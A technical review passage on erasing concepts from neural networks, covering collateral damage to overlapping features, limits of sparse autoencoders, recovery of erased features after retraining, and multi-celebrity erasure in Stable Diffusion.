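Suppose a retained feature has a cosine of ρ with each of s erased features, and the erased features have the same cosine with one another. Projecting out the erased features then removes this fraction of the retained feature's squared length:

sρ² / (1 + (s − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.6, the loss is 36% for one erased feature, 49% for three and 56% for ten, and it never exceeds 60%. The first erasure within a cluster causes most of the loss, because the later vectors largely point in directions the edit has already removed.

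This damage can barely show in an average over the whole dictionary. For example, suppose a dictionary has 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, of which 100 form such a cluster and the rest are unrelated. Projecting out ten of the clustered features removes 56% of the squared length of the other 90 and about 0.4% of the squared length of unrelated features. The average loss is 0.5%, almost the same as if the ten erased features had been unrelated to everything else. An edit targeting a topic will usually affect a cluster, and the features worth protecting are often in that cluster too, since someone who erases hazardous biology, for instance, probably wants to keep ordinary biology.

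Interference also builds up within clusters. Lu and colleagues measure it with local cumulative coherence, which they calculate only over the features relevant to a task. For a set S of features, it is

α(S) = max over i in S of Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|, summed over the other features j in S

If strengths are at most 1 and each probe equals its representation vector, α(S) is the most interference that any one feature's reading can receive from the other features in S. For 20 unrelated features in 2,304 dimensions, α(S) is typically about 0.4. If five of them have cosines of 0.3 with one another, it rises to about 1.5. Because these cosines are positive, when all five features are at full strength, each of their readings would be about 2.2 instead of 1, ignoring interference from the other 15.

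The measure takes the maximum because, as Lu and colleagues argue, the feature with the most interference limits how reliably a model can recover the whole set. They divided the measure by the number of features and used the result to predict which combined tasks a model would fail, without running the model on those tasks. Some of the tasks were two-step questions, such as "When was the author of *1984* born?" For these, they took the model's activations for each step separately, subtracted the average activation for similar prompts, and measured the overlap. They included only questions where the model got both steps right when asked separately.

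In Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on the combined questions fell as overlap rose, with a correlation of −0.855. The correlation is across groups of questions, so overlap predicts individual answers less well. OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B showed similar relationships. Each question involves only two vectors, so the sum contains a single cosine and the experiment doesn't test whether overlaps accumulate.

Lu and colleagues' test of facts in different languages does add up overlaps. It represents each language by many perpendicular directions and sums a fact's overlaps with all of them. Among facts a model knew in English, this total helped predict which ones it would get wrong in another language. This held for every language tested in Llama-3.2-3B, but not for Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. Lu and colleagues didn't erase anything, so these results bear on edits only indirectly. The results do suggest that an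 edit's effect on the worst-affected retained features predicts lost abilities better than its average effect does.

### What sparse autoencoders get wrong

Claims about how many features an edit erases usually count latents, but one latent doesn't always correspond to one feature. A larger autoencoder may split a feature into several latents. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) models an extreme case in which these latents all have the same decoder vector and each is active on a different part of the inputs. If a feature splits into four such latents, erasing all four erases only one feature. A projection does this by removing one dimension, while a conditional edit has to include all four latents in its erase set or it leaves part of the feature behind.

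In absorption, a latent for a general feature stops responding to inputs that activate a more specific latent, which then represents both features. For example, in Peng and colleagues' 512-latent autoencoder for Gemini embeddings, the latent for the prefix "a" was active on 88–99% of inputs with the prefixes "ab", "ap" and "as". In their 2,048-latent autoencoder, the corresponding latent was active on only 24%, 34% and 39% of these inputs, respectively, and separate latents covered most of the rest. A conditional edit that subtracted only the "a" latent would miss most of these inputs. Adding the other three latents to the erase set would also remove the features "ab", "ap" and "as". Projecting out the "a" direction avoids both problems if the direction is estimated well.

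This problem may be partly avoidable. The general latent for "a" returned in Peng and colleagues' largest autoencoders. It also no longer disappeared in the smaller ones when they were allowed to use as many latents at once as the largest.

The list of latents also depends on the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared two autoencoders for GPT-2, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. In the larger one, 657 latents had no close match in the smaller one. The smaller autoencoder reconstructed activations less accurately when those latents were active, so it was apparently missing real features. Someone who used the smaller autoencoder to measure an edit's collateral damage would not notice if the edit destroyed those features.

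Even autoencoders of the same size, trained on the same data, can learn different latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) matched latents between autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M from different random seeds. The average cosine similarity between matched latents fell with larger dictionaries or more latents active at once, and rose with longer training. A list of 100 erased latents from one autoencoder may therefore have no exact counterpart in another. The number of dimensions an edit removes is easier to compare, because it doesn't depend on how an autoencoder divides those dimensions among latents.

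Matching decoder vectors is an imperfect test of whether two latents represent the same feature. In the GPT-2 comparison, pairs with a cosine above 0.5 usually had similar activity too, and one measure of similarity explained 87% of the variance in the other. But Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the two measures can disagree completely, even when both autoencoders reconstruct every activation exactly. Two latents can have the same vector and never be active together, or have perpendicular vectors and always be active together.

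They also show that perpendicular vectors can have the same effect on the output if later layers map both to the same result. Erasing one might not change the model's behaviour when the other is active. Low overlap in one layer therefore doesn't guarantee that two features are independent in the rest of the network.

Some features need more than one dimension. Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points around a circle and found that the autoencoders could keep improving slightly by using dozens of latents, each covering a short arc. If 24 latents cover a circle, erasing all 24 removes one feature and two dimensions. Projecting out only one latent's vector removes one of the circle's two coordinates and leaves the other readable.

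Such features could also crowd others out of the dictionary. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because one common feature took up most of the latents. They leave open whether this happens in real autoencoders. Their strongest argument against it is that autoencoders learned to use only about two latents per dimension when a feature's points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if the feature could be stronger or weaker. That argument applies only if real features vary in this way. Extremely close neighbours are also scarce in Gemma Scope, which suggests that its autoencoders rarely use a great many latents for one feature.

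### Estimates of how much superposition there is

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate how many features a layer effectively uses. They add up how strongly each latent is active over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives each one a share pᵢ. The effective number of features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

If all shares are equal, F is the number of latents. Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons in the layer. In toy models with 20 features and five neurons, values estimated with sparse autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' weights.

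The paper gives two different estimates of the effective number of features, F, in the layer labelled MLP 1 of Pythia-70M, a small language model. About 21,000 latents were active in that layer. The estimate is 5,600 in the text but 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons, in a figure caption. By the same conversion, 5,600 would be about 11 times the number of neurons. F also depends on the autoencoder. In a test on a small network, F levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept rising if the penalty was weak. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks measured in the same way rather than relying on absolute counts.

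The difference between the two estimates hardly matters for projection edits, because the average loss in a tight frame is close to s/d in both cases. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, so erasing ten features would remove an average of 1.78% of each remaining feature's squared length if the model has 5,600 features, and 1.85% if it has 10,000.

The measure also gives very little weight to rare features, which limits its use for questions about erasure because features for hazardous knowledge are probably rare. Suppose ten features split half of all activity evenly and 990 others split the rest evenly. F is then only 199, although there are 1,000 features to preserve or erase.

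### Whether neurons already separate the features

Two recent results go against the standard view that most neurons mix unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. Anthropic (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

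If each feature had its own neuron, editing within that layer would be much simpler. Neuron directions are perpendicular, so setting one neuron to zero leaves the others unchanged. There would be no need to estimate a dictionary, so splitting and differences between training runs would no longer matter. If a neuron represented one feature with positive values and another with negative values, a projection would erase both, but an edit that checked the sign could remove just one.

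The limits would still apply to a transformer's shared activation vector, to which the neurons of every layer add their outputs. The smallest GPT-2 model has 36,864 such neurons and a shared vector of 768 dimensions, so the neurons' output directions have to overlap, however clear each neuron's function is. Removing one neuron's output direction from the shared vector would also remove part of what other neurons add.

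A neuron that mainly represents one concept may be one of many that represent it. Erasing the concept would then require finding all the neurons that contribute to it, and switching them off could damage other concepts that depend on them. A new probe could also recover the concept from any weak secondary activity that remained.

The share of neurons that mix concepts does not measure superposition either. As Shi and colleagues explain, neurons can respond to several features even in a layer with enough dimensions for all of them. Random starting weights can assign several features to one neuron, and training may leave them there. Two perpendicular features can also lie at 45 degrees to two neurons, so that both neurons respond to both features. An edit could still remove either feature without affecting the other, because the features are perpendicular to each other regardless of their angle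 to the neurons.

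## Experiments on networks whose features are known or reshaped

Sparse autoencoders only estimate a network's features, so in an ordinary model it is hard to tell whether erasing one feature damaged another or the autoencoder's dictionary was wrong. In a small network whose features are chosen in advance, the experimenter can avoid this problem by setting the angle between two features, erasing one and measuring exactly what happens to the other. In larger models, researchers can train the feature directions to overlap less and test whether edits become more precise. In these experiments, overlap affects which retained features are damaged and how easily an erased feature comes back.

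### Suppressing one of two opposite features

Samanta and colleagues trained small networks to reconstruct 16 features from four dimensions. Each feature is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the others, with a strength between 0.2 and 1. They trained 100 networks at each of 15 fixed values of the cosine between features A and B, from 0 to −1.

When A and B pointed in opposite directions, projecting out B mainly damaged A. The reported averages imply that squared error rose by about 0.025 for A and about 0.003 for each of the other 14 features. The average error over all 15 retained features rose from 0.0228 to 0.0276, which hides most of the harm to A. LEACE, which is also linear, damaged A almost as much.

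Retraining only B's output weights suppresses B without harming A, but restoring the constant added to B's output partly recovers B. At a threshold with about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B. The detection score after restoration was almost the same when A and B were perpendicular (0.811) as when they were opposite (0.815), so a suppressed feature can survive regardless of its angle to A.

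The opposite pair, A and B, cannot be recovered perfectly. A alone at strength 0.3 makes the same contribution to the activation as A at 0.6 together with B at 0.3, so no method of reading the activation can recover B correctly in both cases.

When the representation vectors could also change during suppression, B's vector shrank from a length of 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the constant no longer helped. The vector shrank even without the penalty on B's output. Samanta and colleagues took networks in which B was suppressed but still represented and trained only the other 15 outputs, and B's vector shrank to 0.0025. When they removed B from the inputs during this training, its vector kept its full length.

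Interference explains the difference. B is independent of the other features, so its contribution to their outputs is noise. With the rest of the network fixed, this noise adds an error proportional to B's variance and to the square of its effect on those outputs. Training on the retained features reduces that error by shrinking B's vector.

Even then, some information about B remained. A linear probe scored 0.508, close to chance, but a probe built from decision trees scored 0.718. Adding noise equal to 10% of the activation's typical size before suppression lowered the decision-tree score to 0.506, so the remaining information was easily disrupted.

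Networks can also learn opposite pairs when none are imposed. In a separate set of 1,200 networks that learned their own vectors, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 5% of cases when they occurred independently and in 48% when they never occurred together. The second condition also made each feature slightly rarer. Features that never occur together are therefore more likely to form pairs that only a conditional edit can separate.

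### Bringing an erased concept back

In Samanta and colleagues' networks, training on the retained features weakened the erased one. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite in networks trained on logical formulas. Each formula is a list of clauses, such as "x₆ and x₁₅ and x₁₁ and x₁₀", and is true if at least one clause is true. Each clause represents a concept, and the first-layer weights show how the network encodes it.

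Kodama and colleagues compared three ways to erase a clause. Gradient ascent trains the network to do worse on the clause. The task-vector method fine-tunes a copy of the network on the clause and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original network's weights. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one on data without the clause. They then retrained the resulting networks for up to 60 steps and recorded when each network again recognised at least 80% of the erased clause's examples. The table gives the median number of steps, with the share of runs that never reached 80% in brackets.

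| Erasure method | Retrained on | Clauses with separate variables | Clauses that share variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | erased clause | 7 (0%) | 6 (0%) |
| Gradient ascent | all clauses | 9 (0%) | 8 (0%) |
| Gradient ascent | other clauses only | 37 (54%) | 25 (17%) |
| Task vector | erased clause | 10 (0%) | 5 (0%) |
| Task vector | all clauses | 10 (0%) | 6 (0%) |
| Task vector | other clauses only | 14 (17%) | 6 (0%) |
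| Distillation | erased clause | 17 (0%) | 14 (0%) |
| Distillation | all clauses | never (100%) | never (100%) |
| Distillation | other clauses only | never (100%) | 59 (94%) |

After erasure by gradient ascent or task vectors, retraining often brought the clause back, even when the retraining data didn't contain it, and the clause returned faster when clauses shared variables. These two methods had barely changed the direction of the weights that encode the clause. Erasure by distillation was much more durable, probably because the new network starts from random weights and never learns the clause.

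In networks edited with a task vector, 91–100% of the weight change during retraining, on average, lay along the line that the erasure had followed. A random change to the four to eight weights involved would give about 30–40%, so the recovery was not random drift. Kodama and colleagues suggest that clauses partly share their encoding, so improving the network on some of them restores weights that the erased clause also uses.

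This may also explain why the two studies disagree. A feature that is independent of everything retained only adds noise, so further training tends to remove it. If an erased feature shares structure with the retained ones, training can rebuild it. Samanta and colleagues similarly note that their theorem no longer holds if B is correlated with the retained features, because part of B's contribution may then be useful.

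The clause experiments provide little evidence about how recovery depends on the number of features erased. Of the 13 configurations, nine erased one clause and four erased two, and the published results pool them. The experiments also aren't a good test of collateral damage, since Kodama and colleagues tuned each method to leave the other clauses intact.

### Which features fade during later training

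A weight edit usually involves some training, so research on forgetting is relevant to the features an edit is meant to keep. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that learn a series of tasks, each with its own features. A fixed random network turns known features into inputs, and a second network learns to classify those inputs through a narrow layer. In two of the variants, 50 features must pass through nine or five dimensions. Training on each new task also includes some examples from earlier ones.

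Because the features were known, Wasilewski and colleagues could present one at a time and record its representation vector. They defined the feature's strength R as the length of this vector, and its overlap S as the sum of the squared components of all other features' vectors along this vector's direction. They then fitted an equation that uses R, S and the time since the feature first appeared to predict how fast R changes.

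Weak features with high overlap lost strength fastest. Strong features lost little strength even when overlap was high, and a few seemed to benefit from it slightly. This pattern was stable across runs, although the fitted coefficients varied. Overlap alone is therefore a poor predictor of which features will weaken.

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, use a measure that combines strength and overlap. They take a feature's allocated capacity from Elhage and colleagues' work on toy models, and in the notation above it simplifies to

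C = R² / (R² + S)

A feature that shares its direction with no other has a capacity of 1. The three colours in a plane each have a capacity of 2/3, for a total of 2, which is the number of dimensions available. With R = 1 and S = 1, the capacity is 1/2, and halving the feature's strength lowers it to 1/5. So the features that Wasilewski and colleagues found most vulnerable are the ones with the least capacity.

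Masip and colleagues distinguish this loss of capacity from a second cause of forgetting, in which a feature's vector moves and its old probe no longer fits. Refitting the probe can repair only the second. In their simplest model, a feature that is inactive during new training receives no update, unless the training method also shrinks all weights. The most damaged features are those that are active but irrelevant to the new task. If this carries over to weight edits, preserving features requires a training objective that depends on them, not just training data that contains them.

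Masip and colleagues also applied the idea to a small image model trained on five pairs of image classes, one pair after another. Overlap between the important features barely changed, but their vectors shrank. Fitting a new readout to the changed vectors restored accuracy on the first task but helped little on the others. These results, which they call preliminary, suggest that a network can lose features without their directions overlapping more.

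Neither study tried to erase anything on purpose, and Wasilewski and colleagues measured the length of vectors without testing how closely it tracks accuracy.

### Correlations, depth and readers that adapt

Toy networks usually have independent features, few layers and fixed readers. Each of these simplifications can change the effect of an edit.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used known features with realistic correlations. The features were 10,000 common words, each either present or absent in a passage of Wikipedia text, and a small network compressed and reconstructed the record of which words were present. When the hidden layer was narrow, or training penalised large weights, related words received overlapping vectors. The presence of "December" then raised the network's output for "Christmas", which usually helps because the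 two words tend to occur together.

When features are correlated, interference can carry part of the signal. Suppose the feature strengths, measured from their averages, vary along no more than d directions, and a network without a ReLU reconstructs them perfectly. If a feature's representation vector has squared length 0.3, 30% of its reading comes from its own vector and the other 70% from the correlated features. Erasing "December" could therefore make "Christmas" harder to read, even if the edit subtracts exactly the right vector. If the features were independent, the same subtraction would usually make the reading of "Christmas" more accurate.

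Correlations also determine how often an overlap matters. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) measure interference by multiplying the cosine between two features by how often they are active together and by the average product of their strengths when they are. At equal strengths, a pair with a cosine of 0.3 that is active together on 1% of inputs interferes less than a pair with a cosine of 0.1 that is active together on 10%. This measure suits a conditional edit but not a projection, whose damage depends on the cosine even if the two features never occur together.

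More layers make suppression harder to reverse. When Samanta and colleagues added a trainable middle layer, suppression lowered the detection score from 0.787 to 0.509, and restoring the constant raised it only to 0.538. Restoring all of B's output weights as well raised it only to 0.688, because the middle layer had also changed. In Masip and colleagues' model, adding layers increased forgetting, and even features that the new task didn't use were affected.

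Readers that adapt can repair some damage by rescaling their results, as in the colour example. No reader can recover A this way in an opposite pair, because the projection removes A completely. The retraining that lets readers recover retained features can also bring erased ones back, as happened in the clause experiments.

### Training features to overlap less

In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf derive a bound on the error of an intervention and then try to reduce that error in a language model. In their theoretical model, each probe equals its feature's representation vector, so applying the probes to features with true strengths z gives Gz, where G is the n × n matrix of inner products between representation vectors. A matrix A turns strengths into output scores, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

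Suppose someone raises the strength of feature j by δ. The scores should become A(z + δeⱼ), where eⱼ is a list with a 1 for feature j and zeros elsewhere. Because the model reads strengths through G, they become AG(z + δeⱼ) instead, so the error in the scores is A(G − I)(z + δeⱼ). A softmax changes its output by at most half as much as its input. Squaring the error, separating the part that depends on δ and averaging over all features gives

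average squared output error ≤ ½‖A‖² × ( E‖(G − I)z‖² + δ²(n − 1)ω )

Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector, E is the average over inputs, and ω is the mean squared cosine between different features. The first term in the brackets is the interference present without any intervention, and the second is the interference the intervention adds.

The second term can't be made small when features greatly outnumber dimensions. By the Welch argument, (n − 1)ω is at least n/d − 1, which is 27.4 for 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions. Random directions already come close to that minimum. The bound is also loose. The squared distance between two lists of probabilities is at most 2, so for this layer the second term is informative only when δ‖A‖ is below about 0.38. Training for lower overlap can still help if the learned vectors overlap more than random ones, as many close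 neighbours in real dictionaries do.

Miller and colleagues fine-tuned an autoencoder with 65,536 features, 20 of them active at a time, on maths problems. They added a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared inner products between decoder vectors, and to save computation they applied it to 1,024 randomly chosen features at each step. They then froze the decoder vectors, inserted the autoencoder after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, and fine-tuned the language model around it. All information has to pass through the autoencoder, so the model has to use the reshaped features.

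The penalty did not significantly change accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths problems. To test interventions, Miller and colleagues found 12 features that represent men's first names and chose 30 problems about a man. Each intervention switched off the feature for the name in the problem and switched on the feature for another name, which made 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in 62.2% of the model's answers without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty. The model solved 60–66% of the problems at every penalty and insertion strength tested, but this is a weak test of collateral damage because the name doesn't affect the arithmetic.

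In Gemma, the penalty helped insert the new name but not remove the old one. The old name almost disappeared from the output in every version, including the one without a penalty. In a repeat with Llama 3.2 1B and 14,336 features, the two strongest penalties did make the old name disappear more often.

The evidence on side effects is mixed. In the Gemma name swaps, the share of the original answer's wording that survived in the same order was 76.3% without a penalty, 77.3% with the strongest penalty, and 74.6% and 73.0% with the two weaker ones. A measure of how much the pattern of active features changed fell from 0.222 to 0.214 with the strongest penalty but rose with the others.

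Some of the gain may come from the model storing fewer features. With the strongest penalty, it used only about two thirds as many as with no penalty. Cutting the number of features, n, by a third reduces (n − 1)ω by about a third, even if the remaining vectors are no better arranged. Maths problems may not need the lost features, but other tasks might.

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reduced overlap by penalising large weights instead. With 80 or more features active at a time, the decoder vectors in use overlapped less on average than random ones. The penalty also raised the success rate of steering, which means adding a feature's vector to change the output. But the steering result comes from an autoencoder with 40 active features, where the average overlap was not below the random level, so below-random overlap can't explain it.

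In models that nobody has reshaped, overlap predicts side effects only some of the time. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 features one at a time in each of four language models and recorded how consistent the effect was and how many features in a later layer changed. In GPT-2-small, the best predictor was how crowded the space around a feature's decoder vector was. In Pythia-70M, the number of other features disturbed depended more on the feature's direct effect on the output scores. All predictions were weaker in Gemma 2 2B, the model that Miller and colleagues reshaped.

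Duan's tests and the name swaps involve one feature or one pair at a time, so they give only indirect evidence about simultaneous edits. The algebra behind Miller and colleagues' bound extends to s features that each change by δ. Every other reading then receives s interference terms instead of one. If the terms have unrelated signs, the squared error added by the intervention grows in proportion to s. If they all have the same sign, as they might within a cluster of related features, the added error grows in proportion to s², so changing ten features could add 100 times as much squared error as changing one.

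## Erasing up to a hundred concepts from image generators

Text-to-image generators offer some of the most direct evidence on erasing many concepts in one edit. Researchers have erased 10, 50 and 100 celebrities at once from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator from 2022, and then measured how often its images of 100 other celebrities were still recognizable. With the better methods, recognition of the others fell by about three to ten percentage points after 100 erasures. But the researchers designed the edits to protect those 100 people. A single erasure can cause a larger drop for similar concepts that were not listed for protection.

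### Redirecting a name

Stable Diffusion 1.4 converts a prompt into embeddings, one vector of 768 numbers for each token. The network that generates the image receives them through cross-attention layers. In each layer, a key matrix determines which regions of the image respond to a token, and a value matrix determines what the token adds there. An embedding c affects the image only through the products Wc, where W is a key or value matrix.

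To erase Snoopy, an edit replaces W with a matrix W′ that gives roughly the same output for "Snoopy" as W gave for "dog". The generator then draws an ordinary dog. The edit removes the concept from what the image network receives, but the text encoder still represents it because the embedding of "Snoopy" doesn't change.

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a method from 2024, chooses the W′ that minimises

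Σᵢ ‖W′cᵢ − Wcᵢ*‖² + Σⱼ ‖W′cⱼ − Wcⱼ‖²

The first sum covers the erased concepts, each with its substitute cᵢ*, and the second covers the retained ones. This is a least-squares problem, so a formula gives the answer within seconds, without training.

Least squares minimises the total error, which doesn't guarantee a small error for every retained concept. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, prove that, when UCE erases one concept, a retained concept moves at least in proportion to its overlap with the erased one. For an erased embedding c and a retained embedding p, their proof gives the exact ratio of the two movements:

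|cᵀN⁻¹p| / (cᵀN⁻¹c), where N = ccᵀ + Σⱼ cⱼcⱼᵀ

The overlap in this formula is weighted by N⁻¹, which makes it very different from a plain cosine. For example, if the only retained concept has a cosine of 0.6 with the erased one, the weighting cancels that overlap and the retained concept doesn't move. The same happens with any number of retained concepts, as long as the erased embedding isn't a weighted sum of theirs. The s + r ≤ d rule for linear edits depends on the same condition, so least squares protects retained concepts exactly whenever exact protection is possible.

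In practice, UCE loses this property because it adds a multiple of the identity matrix to N so that N has an inverse. If embeddings have length one and the multiple is 0.1, a retained concept moves 8% as far as the erased one when their cosine is 0.6, and 48% as far when it is 0.95. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) claims to prove that UCE's error on retained concepts can never reach zero. That can't be true in general, since the error is zero when the retained embeddings are all at right angles to the erased ones. But embeddings of similar concepts overlap, so some error is normal.

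### Ten, fifty and a hundred celebrities

Li and colleagues compared several methods by redirecting 10, 50 or 100 celebrity names to "person". They then prompted the edited generator for 100 other celebrities, using five templates such as "a sketch of [name]", and ran the 500 images through a program that recognises famous faces. They also made 500 images from the erased names. Before any edit, the program recognised 89.7% of the retained celebrities and 90–93% of those to be erased.

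To measure general quality, they generated images from 1,000 everyday captions and calculated the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between these and the unedited model's images. A lower distance means the two sets are more alike.

| Method | Celebrities erased | Retained celebrities recognised | Erased celebrities recognised | FID on everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 10 | 71.2% | 0.2% | 84 |
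| UCE | 50 | 31.9% | 0.0% | 210 |
| UCE | 100 | 20.9% | 0.0% | 185 |
| MACE | 10 | 87.7% | 1.6% | 37 |
| MACE | 50 | 84.3% | 3.4% | 45 |
| MACE | 100 | 80.2% | 4.8% | 50 |
| SPEED | 10 | 89.1% | 1.8% | 30 |
| SPEED | 50 | 88.5% | 3.5% | 39 |
| SPEED | 100 | 85.5% | 5.9% | 45 |

MACE, also from 2024, trains a small module for each concept and merges the modules with a formula. It took about 29 minutes to erase 100 celebrities, compared with five seconds for SPEED and two for UCE. With 500 images per figure, a two-point gap between methods could easily be chance, but SPEED's five-point lead over MACE at 100 erasures probably isn't.

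UCE's poor retention reflects a general breakdown of the generator. A score for how well images match everyday captions fell from 26.5 to 24.1 with 10 celebrities erased and to 13.5 with 50, by which point the images had little to do with the captions. A likely cause is that the edit also shifts embeddings outside the erase and retain lists, including those of ordinary words, and that these shifts grow with each erasure. A shortage of dimensions can't explain the breakdown, because 100 erased and 100 retained names need at most 200 of the 768 dimensions if each name counts as one embedding.

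UCE's results also depend heavily on how researchers run it. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with the same face-recognition program and templates. After 10, 50 and 100 erasures with UCE, retained celebrities were recognisable in 90.9%, 88.3% and 76.8% of images, but erased celebrities were still recognisable in 2.5%, 38.9% and 58.7%. The earlier test had instead found thorough erasure and a ruined generator. Different weights on the two sums in UCE's objective could produce both outcomes. The unedited model also scored higher in the second test, at 97.5% for retained celebrities, so percentages from the two papers are not directly comparable.

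### Changing only what the retained concepts don't use

SPEED restricts the edit to the null space of the retained concepts, changing the weights only along directions orthogonal to every retained embedding. This is meant to eliminate the error on those concepts. AlphaEdit uses the same approach for language models.

Each additional concept to preserve usually removes one direction available for editing. With d dimensions and a preserved set of rank r, only d − r directions remain. For erasing artists, Li and colleagues started with 1,734 styles to preserve, more than twice the number of dimensions. If those embeddings span the space, no directions remain, and preserving every style exactly would rule out any edit.

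The usual workaround is to treat directions that the retained embeddings barely use as if they were unused. Zhang and colleagues, whose method relies on the same null space, calculate that if the edit protects only the k most heavily used directions, a retained concept moves by at most the size of the update multiplied by the next singular value. That singular value measures how heavily the retained set uses the strongest unprotected direction. The limit on this movement is small at first, but it rises as the retained set spreads over more of the space.

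Li and colleagues shorten the list of concepts to protect. They first calculate the update that would erase the targets with no protection, then measure how far it would move each concept on the list. They keep only the concepts that would move more than average, because protecting one that would barely move uses up a direction for little benefit. This selects close neighbours of the erased concepts, and an edit within a cluster damages such neighbours most.

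Two further steps refine the protection:

- **Variations on the remaining concepts.** SPEED adds ten slightly altered copies of each remaining concept and filters them in the same way. The copies differ from the originals only along the direction to which W is least sensitive, so together they raise the rank by at most one.
- **Fixed inputs.** Every prompt begins with the same start token, and the generator also uses an empty prompt as a reference. SPEED requires the outputs for both to stay exactly the same.

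The choice of concepts to protect made the largest difference when Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style. With the plain null-space method, the average FID for four other artists was 50.4. Fixing the start token and empty prompt lowered it to 48.2. Shortening the list of protected concepts then lowered it to 38.0, and adding the copies lowered it to 29.4. A longer list gave worse results, as expected from the rank argument, but shortening the list too much also hurt because it left too many similar styles unprotected.

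The celebrity test is easier for this part of the method because its retained set has only 100 names, which leaves at least 668 free directions even without any selection. SPEED's good results there show that it can erase 100 concepts when exact protection is easily possible, but they are weaker evidence of what happens when the concepts worth protecting outnumber the dimensions.

A target that lies almost within the span of the retained concepts is also hard to erase. In Zhang and colleagues' formula for one target, the size of the update is inversely proportional to the length of the part of the target's embedding outside that span. The same magnification limits exact linear edits when the erased and retained spans are close together. A large update can strongly affect any embedding that isn't on the list. SPEED penalises large updates, so it erases such a target incompletely. If the outside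 part has squared length q, SPEED's basic objective moves the output a fraction q/(1 + q) of the way to the substitute, which is halfway when q = 1.

### Why exact protection still changes the images

Zhang and colleagues tested their null-space method by erasing one of ten object classes at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A classifier's accuracy on images of the other nine fell by 2.4 points on average, compared with 6.7 points under UCE. The 2.4-point drop means that protection was not exact in practice.

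They attribute the remaining loss to the text encoder, which adds a vector for each token's position in the prompt and then mixes information between tokens. The embedding of "church" in "a church on a hill" therefore differs from the one on the protected list, so the edit can change it while leaving the listed vector alone. In FLUX, a newer image generator, they edited the layer that looks up each token's vector, before position and context have any effect. The other classes then lost 0.6 points, compared with 2.2 under UCE.

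A retained concept may also need to be counted more than once. A celebrity's name produces different embeddings in prompts for a sketch, a portrait and an official photograph, and protecting all three may take three dimensions. SPEED has another source of loss, because its protected list leaves out the celebrities that erasure affects less, though the test still includes them.

### Rotating concepts without merging them

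Orthogonal Concept Erasure, a method by Sun, Yu and colleagues, multiplies W by an orthogonal matrix P, which rotates or reflects all the layer's outputs together and preserves their lengths and the angles between them. A small experiment on pictures of a cat motivated the design. Halving the weights had almost no effect, rotating the whole layer changed what the picture showed, and rotating each column of W separately ruined the image.

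Unlike a projection, a rotation removes no information. Multiplying the new output by the transpose of P restores the old one exactly, so any two prompts that W distinguished remain distinguishable. A rotation also can't merge a celebrity with "person", because it preserves distances. If the output for "person" stays where it was, the celebrity's output stays just as far from it.

Erasure still works because the edit rotates the keys but not the query vectors that the image network compares them with, so a rotated key no longer matches the regions it used to match. By the stricter standards of erasure, the concept is still there, because anyone who knew P could recover every name.

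For a single concept, Sun and colleagues use UCE's objective with PW in place of W′. They find the best rotation P with a classical formula. They multiply the matrix of desired outputs by the transpose of the matrix of original outputs, take the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ of the product, and set P = UVᵀ.

This objective works less well when 100 celebrities share one substitute, because no rotation can send 100 different vectors to the same place. Sun and colleagues therefore switch to an objective that turns the whole span of the erased outputs away from directions at right angles to the substitute. With 100 celebrities erased, the new objective raised recognition of the retained celebrities from 91.4% to 94.4% and lowered recognition of the erased ones from 7.6% to 3.4%.

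In the simplified case where the substitute's output is at right angles to all the erased outputs, the formula reverses at most s directions and leaves every other direction unchanged. Reversing a direction moves a retained vector twice as far as projecting that direction out would. Rotation therefore doesn't avoid damage from overlap, and it relies on the retained set to determine which directions it can safely reverse.

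Reversal may also explain a disagreement about which matrices to edit. Sun and colleagues edit only the keys. In SPEED's tests, editing only the keys barely weakened Van Gogh's style, while editing only the values erased it effectively. But SPEED replaces a name's key with the key of its substitute, which still receives attention from the image. Sun and colleagues reverse the key, so it gets a low score wherever the original got a high one, and the name has little effect on the image.

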